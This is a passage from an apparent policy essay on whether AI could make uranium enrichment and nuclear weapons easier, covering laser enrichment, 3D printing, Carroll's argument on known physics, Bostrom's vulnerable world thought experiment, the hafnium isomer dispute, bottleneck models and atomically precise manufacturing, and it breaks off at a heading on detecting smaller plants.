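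By 2026, 3D printing was routine in aerospace and medicine. It had also entered the civil nuclear industry, where an American power station began using printed parts in 2021. Governments have started to treat the technology as sensitive, and in September 2024 the US Commerce Department added some industrial printers to its export controls. No publicly known enrichment programme has depended on printing, so the 2015 warning has not come true, although secrecy would make an early case hard to detect.

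AI could weaken the sceptics' best argument. Printing still depends most on human experience for choosing settings, spotting flaws and learning from failed attempts, and AI is getting good at these tasks.

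## Whether AI could find a route physicists have missed

Lasers and 3D printing are known technologies that people can study. Another worry is that a much more capable AI could find a cheaper route to nuclear weapons that nobody has thought of. People have failed to foresee many discoveries, and a more capable AI would presumably make more of them, so our inability to name such a route today may be weak evidence that none exists.

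How weak it is depends on how well people have already searched. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that an easy route exists, and let d be the probability that the search so far would have found it. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 10 percent. If the search had a 50 percent chance of succeeding, its failure lowers the probability to about 5 percent. If it had a 90 percent chance, its failure lowers the probability to about 1 percent. The argument from unknown discoveries is effectively a claim that d is small because human physicists are poor searchers compared with future AI systems. That is sometimes true. Most researchers trusted the Exponential Time Hypothesis until AI refuted it in October 2026.

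Taken alone, though, the argument would apply equally well to a perpetual motion machine, which nobody has found either. The two cases differ in p, and the best guide to p is what physicists know about the laws involved.

### Why a new law of physics is unlikely to help

The physicist Sean Carroll has made the best-known case that no surprises remain in this area. In *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), he argued that a handful of particles and forces account for everything people meet in ordinary life. He thinks physics as a whole is far from finished. For example, nobody knows what dark matter is. His claim covers only a limited range of conditions, but that range includes nuclear reactions.

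*The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) gives the full argument, which relies on a special feature of modern particle theory. A quantum field theory comes with a stated range in which it applies, expressed as energy per particle, and unknown phenomena above that range have almost no effect on predictions within it. Once experiments have confirmed the theory up to some energy, physicists can therefore trust it below that energy, even in situations that nobody has tested. Older theories had no stated range. Newton's law of gravity turned out to be wrong where gravity is strong, but physicists could not have worked out from the law itself that it would fail there rather than at very weak gravity or very high speeds.

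Physicists measure these energies in electronvolts (eV). A chemical reaction typically involves a few eV per particle, and nuclear reactions involve 10⁸ eV or less. Particle accelerators have thoroughly explored collisions up to about 10¹¹ eV. Carroll sets the upper limit of everyday life at 10⁹ eV to be safe, which is still about 100 times lower than the top of the tested range.

An undiscovered particle or force could still matter if it acted at low energies. Carroll argues that any particle that interacts with ordinary matter can also be made by colliding ordinary matter, so accelerators should have produced signs of it. An experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured the number of kinds of light, neutrino-like particle as 2.984, give or take 0.008, and physicists already know of three. This rules out another light particle that interacts at least as strongly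 as a neutrino does. Neutrinos hardly interact at all. About 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one interacts with an atom in the body. Other experiments have shown that any unknown force reaching further than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity. New particles may well exist, but they would be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to build a machine with.

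Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a computer science blog, asks whether leading minds of almost any era would have said they understood everyday physics. The ancient Greeks probably thought they did, and so did physicists after Newton. This is a good reason to ignore how confident physicists feel. But a century ago, physicists could have listed ordinary facts they could not explain, such as why a table does not collapse or why there are different elements. Uranium was also a puzzle, because Henri Becquerel had found in 1896 that it gave off radiation with no apparent source of energy. Today's known gaps are mostly in places like black holes and the early universe.

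Carroll accepts that he has not proved his case, and he lists some loopholes, such as a force that depends on how particles are arranged in a way current theory does not allow. He knows of no careful study of this and sees little reason to expect it. An AI might investigate such loopholes, but nothing about enrichment suggests that one of them would help.

### What the known laws leave open

Physicists can know the laws of nature without knowing everything those laws permit. Carroll wrote in 2010 that physicists did not understand high-temperature superconductivity, although nobody expected to need a new particle to explain it. Researchers discovered high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, by testing materials in the 1980s. Physicists had known the equations for electrons in solids for about half a century by then, but could not work out from them that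 such materials existed.

Enrichment has a similar history. Diffusion, centrifuges and lasers all rely on laws that physicists knew by 1930, three decades before anyone built a laser. Carroll thinks the pion, a particle identified in 1947, was arguably the last discovery in fundamental physics to be used in technology. Since then, technology has advanced through better ways of manipulating known particles and forces. If he is right, cheap enrichment is unlikely to come from a new law of physics, but it could still come from a new device.

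Known physical laws still limit what a device could do, and they limit some goals much more than others. Flames, batteries and chemical reactions supply a few electronvolts per atom, while changes inside a nucleus usually involve millions. Ordinary chemistry therefore doesn't set off nuclear reactions, and a bomb made from household materials is very implausible. Enrichment only sorts nuclei, and today's plants still use far more energy than the physical minimum. An AI is therefore much more likely to find an unexpected improvement in enrichment than a way to do without it.

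### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would have happened if the atomic bomb had needed only common materials. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

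Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes an imaginary history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that a nuclear bomb can be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but few of his colleagues will stop publishing related work unless he explains the danger, and explaining it would spread the knowledge. The government might close every physics department, but the excluded students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover the method independently.

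Confiscating the materials would be no easier, since glass and metal are everywhere. Even in the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live under constant surveillance. If millions of people could make a bomb, this destruction would require only a tiny fraction of them to want it.

Bostrom concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." He is right in the sense that nobody in 1933 knew how hard it would be. Fissile material was scarce because it was hard to make, not because of any treaty. Governments built their controls around that difficulty, which they could not have counted on.

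The story is not evidence that an easy route exists. Bostrom says the bomb in it is impossible. He leaves open the wider question of whether the urn contains any black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not. The luck he describes depended on what people knew in 1933. The physical laws that made bombs difficult then will not change, so the difficulty does not depend on continued luck. It could disappear only if someone found a way around it, and Bostrom assumes such a way for his thought experiment without giving any reason to expect one.

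Bostrom also considers a "moderately easy" version, in which a small team with some skill needs a year to make one weapon. He thinks most cities would probably survive, although well-funded terrorist groups would become much more dangerous. Enrichment could also become easier by degrees. A discovery that let a few more governments enrich uranium would be a serious security problem, even if it fell far short of making nuclear weapons easy to build.

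### How expert judgements have turned out

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, made a famous mistake about nuclear energy in September 1933, when he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, his remark was perfectly reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam from a new accelerator, and on average these reactions used far more energy than they released.

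That limit applied to one method, but Rutherford worded it as if it applied to every method, and so did the newspapers. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported that experiments had proved the hope of atomic energy to be moonshine. The speech annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk in London, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. His idea depended on the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before.

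Rutherford may not have meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford had seen how neutrons might release nuclear energy, and played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared this energy might become available before people had learned to live in peace. His motives are hard to establish so long afterwards, but if Jenkin is right, Rutherford was hiding what he foresaw, and the best-known example of a physicist failing to see what was coming is not a real one.

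In early 1939, a few months after the discovery of fission, Niels Bohr said that nobody could separate enough uranium for a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory". SHIPS Education's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939* comments that this is largely what happened. The wartime project employed more than 100,000 people, many of them at plants such as the one at Oak Ridge, and cost nearly one percent of a year's national output. Bohr was right that separation would take industry on an enormous scale, but the effective limit he had identified depended on how much a government would spend, and he underestimated what a government at war would pay.

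The episode that best supports the argument from unknown discoveries came a year later. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a six-page memorandum that drastically cut the estimate of how much material a bomb would need. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, writes that people at the time assumed such a weapon was well beyond what was possible. Britain's committee on atomic energy was about to disband when the memorandum arrived, according to Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) credits the document with starting the British nuclear programme, which later merged with the American one.

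Frisch and Peierls reconsidered a question that others thought they had answered, without discovering a new law or building equipment. AI now does this kind of work well. But fission had been discovered only fifteen months earlier, and very few people had done the calculation. Several governments have since spent decades checking such calculations against experiments, so another error that large is much less likely to have survived. The memorandum lowered the estimate of how much material a bomb would need, but it didn't make separation easier, and a bomb would still require factories.

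The sceptics were right in the dispute over the metal hafnium. Some nuclei can stay for years in an excited state called a nuclear isomer, releasing their extra energy slowly. In 1999 Carl Collins and his colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine made one hafnium isomer release its energy faster. If true, this might have led to a powerful explosive that needed no fissile material. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) follows the dispute over the next five years.

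The reported increase was a few percent, small enough to be a fluke. Other physicists soon pointed out that it would require the nuclei to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory predicted, though they saw a small chance that the atoms' electrons were somehow helping. JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, called the experiment "inconclusive, at best" and recommended a decisive test.

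A team from three national laboratories carried it out at Argonne with X-rays more than 100,000 times as intense. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001) says the team expected an enormous signal if the claim was correct, but saw nothing. Collins objected that aluminium in the sample had blocked the X-rays that mattered. The team removed the aluminium, repeated the experiment in 2002 and again found nothing. Collins rejected that result too and reported new positive results, but critics said he had not given enough detail for anyone to assess them. A member of the Pentagon's hafnium panel calculated that, even if Collins was right, triggering the hafnium would take several times more energy than it released.

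The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, kept funding the work anyway. It had budgeted $30 million for 2004 and 2005 before cutting that roughly in half. *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, by Peter Zimmerman, a government arms control scientist, helps explain why the idea lasted. Zimmerman commissioned the JASON review because he thought the claim was wrong but was afraid of dismissing a real discovery. He did not want to be remembered like Stanford Hooper, the admiral who turned Enrico Fermi away when Fermi asked the US Navy to fund fission research in 1939. The State Department put isomer weapons on an export control list, reasoning that they were impossible at present but that fission had gone from discovery to Hiroshima in less than seven years.

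The comparison with fission was poor. Laboratories in several countries confirmed fission within weeks of hearing about it, whereas other researchers who looked for the hafnium effect with better equipment did not find it.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these episodes, because people retell famous misjudgements and forget most of the failed shortcuts. The strength of the case against each idea is a better guide. Rutherford had good evidence about one method, Bohr had a guess about what a government would pay, and the early pessimists about the bomb had calculations that hardly anyone had checked. Critics of the hafnium claim had a numerical prediction from a well-tested theory, and the claim differed from it by a factor of a million. If an AI proposed a new route, it would deserve consideration if the objections were like the first three, but a great deal of suspicion if they were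 like the fourth.

### How to set a probability

One way to estimate the chance of an unknown route is to count the discoveries it would need. If a route needs n independent discoveries, each with probability q of happening in a given period, the probability that all of them happen is qⁿ. With five discoveries at 30 percent each, that is about 0.24 percent. If AI doubled the chance of each one to 60 percent, the total would rise 32-fold, to 7.8 percent. A route that needs more discoveries is less likely, but a general improvement in research raises its chances by a larger factor.

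The numbers here are invented, and the method is easy to misuse. Anyone can make a route look hopeless by dividing it into more and more steps. The steps are also not really independent, because an AI good enough to solve one hard problem is probably good enough to solve the next. There may also be more than one route. If there were twenty separate routes, each with a 0.24 percent chance, the chance that at least one works would be nearly 5 percent. But a route has to be specific enough for someone to say what discoveries it needs, which excludes "something nobody has thought of."

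How much a discovery depends on experiments also matters, because AI speeds up calculation far more than experiments. Frisch and Peierls needed only calculations on paper, while testing the hafnium claim took one of the world's most powerful X-ray sources and two rounds of measurement. A surprise is therefore most likely where existing data and known equations are enough to settle the question. No enrichment method has so far reached industrial use through calculation alone, though an AI could certainly use calculation to decide which experiments are worth doing.

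Very small estimates need one more correction, for mistakes in the reasoning behind them. Bostrom gives the example of an American nuclear test in 1954 that was far more powerful than its designers had calculated, because they wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. If an argument puts the probability of an event at a, but has a chance f of being flawed, and the event would have probability b if it were flawed, the overall probability is

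(1 − f)a + fb.

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an easy route at one in a million, but there is a one percent chance that the analysis is wrong. If the chance of an easy route would be one percent in that case, the overall chance is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original estimate. Below a certain point, a lower calculated risk adds very little reassurance, and having someone else check the analysis is worth more.

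Few people have published estimates of this kind. In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, Aird and Aldred rated AI-assisted weapons production or design as medium to low in likelihood and medium to high in importance. They rated atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of building objects atom by atom, as less likely but more important. They describe their ratings as quick, rough guesses, and they finished the work in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI. For other new production methods, they entered only a question mark, which is probably still the right entry for methods that nobody can name.

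A low probability can still justify action because ignoring a real shortcut could lead to the destruction of a city, while investigating a false one takes some money and time. If a precaution means giving up C and would prevent a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C / L. When L is a thousand times larger than C, any probability above 0.1 percent is enough. The case is therefore much stronger for precautions that require little. The State Department paid JASON only a token amount for its hafnium review, which was good value even though the claim was almost certainly wrong. Constant surveillance of everyone, which Bostrom thinks a world of easy nukes would need, would mean giving up so much that a remote possibility could not justify it.

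False alarms can do harm beyond wasting money. One of the Pentagon's hafnium panellists was convinced that the weapon could not work, but worried about how countries without nuclear weapons would react to publicity about it. Supporters of the project also argued for a loophole in test ban treaties, claiming that the treaties would not cover a hafnium bomb because it would not count as a nuclear weapon. The State Department's lawyers rejected this argument.

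### Reasoning under secrecy

In uranium enrichment, a lack of published results is weaker evidence that nobody has succeeded than it is in most fields. A government that found a cheaper way to enrich uranium would classify it, as Australia and the United States did with SILEX, and a responsible scientist might tell nobody. Aird and Aldred say they removed some of their analysis because it might be hazardous to publish. Readers cannot tell whether the missing parts were alarming or the two were just being careful.

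A sudden stop in publishing can reveal secret research. During the Second World War, physicists in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing on fission and worked out that the United States had a secret project.

People who know that something is secret can also assume too much about it. Before the JASON review, a US intelligence official briefed Zimmerman on a large, expensive Russian site whose purpose nobody knew. The Russians had shown some interest in isomers, so the analysts concluded that they were probably developing them at the site. The analysts had no direct evidence for this and assumed that one thing they did not understand explained another. AI could make this mistake more common, since a rumour that another country's AI has found a shortcut would be hard to disprove.

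Secrecy also protects bad science. In *Imaginary Weapons*, a review of a book about the hafnium affair, Gibbons (2007) observes that classifying the subject made it harder for other scientists to examine the project. Supporters later arranged another experiment, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and invited critics to comment on the plans. Zimmerman suggested controls that would have stopped the experimenters from adjusting their instruments to favour the result they wanted, but they rejected all of his suggestions. He later heard that an evaluation board considered the experiment a success, but nobody had published the results when he wrote about it. A secret claim of success that independent scientists cannot check should therefore count for less than a published one.

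An AI company would be in Szilard's position if its model proposed what looked like a new route. It would need nuclear specialists to check the idea, but consulting them would spread knowledge of it. Publishing the idea to get it checked would be reckless, while keeping it inside the company would leave the judgement to people who might not be able to tell a sound proposal like Frisch and Peierls's from an unsound one like Collins's. A small group of outside scientists with security clearances and no stake in the answer, like the JASON panel, is probably the best compromise. Such a group can only advise, though. The Pentagon's hafnium programme continued for several years after the JASON review, and ended only after a newspaper magazine ran a cover story about it and Congress cut its funding.

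## How fast a design becomes a working plant

Even if an AI found a better way to enrich uranium and wrote out a complete design, somebody would still have to build a prototype, run it long enough to discover its faults, make the equipment in quantity and build the plant. Laser enrichment was always physically possible, yet SILEX has taken about thirty years to get from its invention to a licence for a plant in Kentucky that does not exist yet. How much AI could shorten such a delay depends largely on how much of the time is spent thinking.

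### When only the thinking gets faster

Let s be the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, and suppose that AI makes the thinking k times faster. The fraction of the original time that remains is

(1 − s) + s/k.

This is Amdahl's law again, applied to time instead of cost. The term 1 − s represents everything else, such as building, testing and waiting, and stays the same however large k becomes.

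Suppose a ten-year project includes three years of thinking. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster would cut those three years to eleven days, but the project would still take just over seven years. Doubling the speed of thought would cut the project to eight and a half years, while going from a hundredfold to an infinite speed-up would save only the last eleven days.

Machines that speed up the physical work change the result far more. If they do it m times faster, the fraction that remains is

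(1 − s)/m + s/k,

and with m = 10 the project takes about nine months. That assumes machines can speed up everything in the seven years. Suppose instead that four of them go into building and three into waiting, for example for a test machine to show whether it wears out, or for a regulator to reach a decision. Robots that build ten times faster then leave a project of nearly three and a half years, almost all of it waiting.

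The formula also treats the amount of physical work as fixed, although better thinking can reduce it. If the seven years consisted of seven one-year rounds of building and testing a prototype, and better design eliminated four of them, the project would take about three years, even without robots. A forecast that keeps the physical share constant can therefore underestimate AI's effect.

### What holds a very capable AI back

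In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Drawing on economics, he argues that an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and that a world with plenty of intelligence may likewise be short of something else.

He lists five things that might limit AI. The speed of the outside world limits how fast experiments can run, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and even a much more intelligent system could predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and institutions. Physical laws also limit AI, for example by setting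 a minimum energy for erasing a bit.

For an enrichment plant, the first two are probably the most serious, because engineers learn how long equipment lasts by running it. The human limits are weaker for a government acting in secret because it needs no public hearing, though hiding a project causes its own delays.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a quick experiment to replace a slow one. In biology, he guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit a hundred years into one, because experiments and new equipment take time and need some minimum number of attempts. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of his essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That doubt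 is reasonable, but finding a way around them could itself take years.

A tenfold speed-up may be too much to expect in enrichment. Amodei bases his guess partly on discoveries that people could have made much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. In laser enrichment, by contrast, the idea came early, and the decades went into making large and expensive equipment work. But physicists understand a gas much better than a living cell, so calculation could replace more of the experiments.

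In *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu apply a similar idea to the whole economy. They use a standard economic formula in which output Y depends on physical capacity P and intelligence I:

Y = [aP^ρ + (1 − a)I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here a sets the weight of each input, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, neither is much use without the other. As an invented example, if a = ½ and ρ = −1, an economy with P = 1 and I = 1 produces 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount can raise it above 2. As an everyday example, Kording told Penn Today that a more intelligent person could probably restack a pile of books faster, but that hands need a certain minimum time.

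The ceiling of 2 holds only while physical capacity stays the same, and doubling P would double it. A reader of Kording's blog post *Intelligence saturation* objected that robots may be limited more by intelligence than by hardware, in which case better AI would also increase physical capacity. Binder makes the same argument. If they are right, intelligence still saturates, but the ceiling keeps rising as the number of robots grows.

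### The case for decades

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in the models does not produce a sudden change in the economy.

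Electricity is one precedent for slow gains from a new technology. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. They had to learn how to do this by experimenting.

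Narayanan and Kapoor also compare two systems that learn by trial and error. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess after playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, since better cars can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But that process took more than two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game and developers had to expand testing cautiously. They add that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so each organisation may have to learn some of it for itself.

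Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), applies this to AI that improves itself. It argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Much of this evidence concerns how long millions of people and companies take to change how they work, which matters less for nuclear weapons. A government that wants one enrichment plant does not need anyone else to adopt the technology, and it may tolerate accidents that would end a car company's trials. But it still has to learn on real equipment. When an expensive machine breaks, the government learns something but has to repair or replace the machine before it can try again.

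Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, that the first dangerous use of AI could come long before it takes over the last human job. She says the most cautious adopters determine when AI takes that last job, but regulation and consumer preferences do not restrain harmful uses in the same way. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

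Cotra also asks whether AI could learn mostly from games and simulations, then apply its skills to messier tasks in the real world. Narayanan agrees that this would count heavily against his speed limit. Enrichment should be easier to simulate than a hospital or a city street, since it involves well-understood gases and machines instead of people. But a simulation's accuracy depends on its data, and nobody has data on how a new kind of machine fails after a year of continuous use.

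*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) gives some support to the idea of a speed limit. It reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The generalists in Anthropic's later exercise on crop disease benefited much more from AI, perhaps because they only had to write plans, or perhaps because they used a newer model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a new laboratory trial with current models.

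If AI does help more with thinking than with physical work, the bottleneck should move to later stages, such as testing and checking. In the formula, as s/k shrinks, 1 − s makes up more of the total. Laboratories might then build up a backlog of untested ideas. This wouldn't mean that science had slowed down, because laboratories could choose the best ideas to test and might waste fewer experiments.

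### Factories that build factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes what might happen if physical work also sped up. The research organisation, which studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the piece a rough note and is less confident than usual in its conclusions. The note divides the process into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers. Some models follow each worker through cameras and microphones and give advice on the spot, while others reorganise the factory. Forethought estimates a twofold gain from bringing individual workers closer to the level of the best, a threefold gain from managing every firm as well as the top firms are managed, and another twofold gain as people whose office jobs have disappeared move into manual work. The product is a twelvefold gain, which the note rounds to about ten.

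Each of the three factors is a guess. The largest depends on the assumption that better planning can bring an average firm up to the level of a top one, even though the top firm may also have better machines or a better location. This stage could matter more for proliferation than the later ones because it needs no robots. A government with money and willing workers but few experienced engineers could use AI to give every worker an expert supervisor. The result with the 153 novices suggests that the models of 2025 were not yet good at this kind of supervision, at least in biology.

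In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought uses two methods to estimate that fully automated factories could double in about a year, even with today's machinery.

One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment, so if they had made only new factories, they could have duplicated their own in about two years. Better management by AI might halve that time. The other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker, it does the work of six people who earn $40,000 each and pays for itself in five months. Forethought raises this to about a year, because the robots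 would also need new factories, which take time to build and are expensive to build quickly.

The note is not entirely consistent, since its appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy was similar, but it is not fully independent support, because Forethought thanks him for suggesting the first of its two methods.

In the third stage, tiny machines build things on the scale of atoms and molecules. Forethought guesses how fast these machines could multiply by looking at organisms, since smaller ones generally reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time for robots.

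Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so growing a thousandfold takes about ten doubling times.

| Doubling time | Time for thousandfold growth |
|---|---|
| Six years, the latest figure for robots | 60 years |
| Three years | 30 years |
| One year | 10 years |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | About 5 years |
| Six weeks, as for rats | About 14 months |
| Three days, roughly as for fruit flies | One month |

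In the row with a changing rate, growth speeds up because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The first three doublings in that row take three years, and the last seven take less than two and a half years.

Many countries already have enough steelworks, machine shops and power stations to equip a single enrichment plant, without anything like a thousandfold growth in industry. An industrial explosion would therefore affect how many plants a state could build, and how cheaply, more than how soon it could finish the first. The timing of the first plant depends more on design, testing and construction.

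Robots were still some way from the second stage in late 2026. Reliability is one of the obstacles, because errors accumulate when one step depends on another. If a robot got each step right 99 percent of the time and nobody corrected the failures, a job with 69 steps would succeed only about half the time.

### Energy, mines and building sites

For simplicity, Forethought's estimate leaves out shortages of resources such as energy. A solar-powered factory that copied itself would also have to make solar panels for the copy. Panels have typically taken between one and four years to generate as much energy as went into making them, so a factory that relied on them alone could not double faster than that. Wind turbines in a windy place can generate that much in about half a year. Both would also need a lot of energy storage, because aluminium smelters and some other plants cannot tolerate a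 long power cut.

This limit comes from the panels, not from sunlight. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a few days on sunlight, water and nutrients. Existing power stations could also supply the first few doublings. The physical limit on energy is much further away. Forethought calculates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, if each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when the note appeared, so the number could grow a billionfold, or thirty doublings, before energy ran out.

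Mining is a different problem because a new mine often takes more than a decade to open. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold between the planning of a mine and its opening. Forethought doubts that raw materials would set the final limit, since economies have always responded to shortages by using less, finding substitutes or improving their mines. But those economies grew by only a few percent a year. A stronger reason for doubt is that much of the decade goes on surveys, permits and raising money, which a government in a hurry could shorten with AI's help.

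Construction may be the slowest part. A large factory usually takes one to two years to build, but robots that doubled in five months would need new factories within weeks, about fifty times faster. Forethought accepts that this would be extremely expensive and probably impossible with present technology, so it settles on a longer doubling time. It points out that companies have built very ambitious factories in less than a year, and that owners could convert existing factories before building new ones.

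The estimate also assumes that automated factories would reinvest all their output in further growth. Economies today reinvest only about a fifth of theirs. At that rate, each doubling would take five times as long, and ten doublings would take fifty years instead of ten.

For one enrichment plant, the objections about energy and mining hardly matter. A centrifuge plant uses little electricity by industrial standards, and its materials are a tiny part of what industry handles. Construction time matters a great deal, but it depends on the builder. The wartime builders of K-25 needed about a third of the time that the current extension of the French centrifuge plant will take. A government willing to build as the Manhattan Project did could save more time that way than by waiting for better robots.

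### Building with single atoms

Atomically precise manufacturing, the basis of Forethought's third stage, would build objects by putting atoms or molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) says it would assemble large objects from abundant materials according to a data file. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* compares it to a perfect 3D printer that could make anything.

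The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since the 1980s that it is possible to build "assemblers", machines that would hold reactive molecules in the right positions until they bonded. Living cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which reads genetic instructions and joins small molecules in the order they specify to make a protein. Assemblers could work with a much wider range of materials. If they could also make more assemblers, production would grow very quickly.

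The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought this was physically impossible. *Drexler Smalley Debate*, which the American Chemical Society's magazine C&EN published in 2003, gives his two main objections. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, is that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling many neighbouring atoms at once, and an assembler's fingers, themselves made of atoms, would not all fit in the space. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, is that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released.

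Drexler replied in an open letter, published by the Foresight Institute, that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither had nor needed such fingers to position reactive molecules. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that living things cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said he was proposing machines that worked mechanically, without water. Biology therefore shows that molecular machines can build complicated things, but it does not settle whether they could build what engineers want.

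According to C&EN, Smalley also spoke out because he feared that nanotechnology would lose its public support if people talked about its dangers. Bill Joy's 2000 essay, which contrasted the new technologies with nuclear weapons, was a prominent example of such talk. Smalley's motive does not weaken the chemical objections, which chemists can judge for themselves.

It is still unclear whether advanced nanotechnology is feasible. In 2015, Open Philanthropy found little consensus on that question or on when the technology might arrive. Chemists have built a variety of simple molecular machines, but nothing like a general assembler. Ben Snodin, a researcher whose work 80,000 Hours relies on, guessed that there was a 20 to 70 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle, and a 4 to 5 percent chance that it would arrive by 2040, though he called the second guess unstable.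 From these figures, the chance of it arriving by 2040 is roughly 6 to 25 percent if it is possible.

Those guesses date from about 2022, and AI research has since become far more capable. 80,000 Hours expects that automated research could shorten the wait considerably. In the bottleneck formula, s may be unusually large here because designing molecules is mostly calculation, and AI is already good at some of it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. The first assembler would be harder, because people would have to build it with much cruder tools, and a design that worked on a computer might fail because of something the calculation left out.

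If the technology worked, it could make the equipment for an enrichment plant quickly and cheaply, without many suppliers. It could also produce materials with fewer flaws than today's, which would change the limits now set by known materials. The physical work, which keeps the hypothetical ten-year project above seven years, could become quite a small share of the total.

An assembler could rearrange atoms, but it could not turn carbon or uranium-238 into uranium-235, so its owner would still need natural uranium and some way to separate the isotopes. A kilogram of natural uranium contains about 2.5 × 10²⁴ atoms, and a machine that sorted a million every second would need about 80 billion years to get through them. The work would take an enormous number of machines, each able to tell apart two isotopes with almost identical chemistry. If the machines could copy themselves, there might be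 enough of them, but nobody has shown how they would tell the isotopes apart.

80,000 Hours warns that widespread access to the technology could let many people produce things as destructive as nuclear weapons. For nuclear weapons themselves, the warning applies only to people who can get uranium or already enriched material. It applies more directly to weapons made of common elements. 80,000 Hours also thinks there would very likely be early signs, such as companies forming to develop the technology. Such signs seem less certain if most of the development happens on an AI company's computers.

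## Whether smaller plants could be detected

A government that discovers a secret enrichment plant early can negotiate, impose sanctions or threaten force. It has far fewer choices once the plant has enriched enough uranium for a weapon. Plant size matters for policy mainly because large plants have been easier to find in time. The fear is that lasers, 3D printing and AI could lead governments to discover a plant too late or not at all.

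### What inspectors and satellites look for

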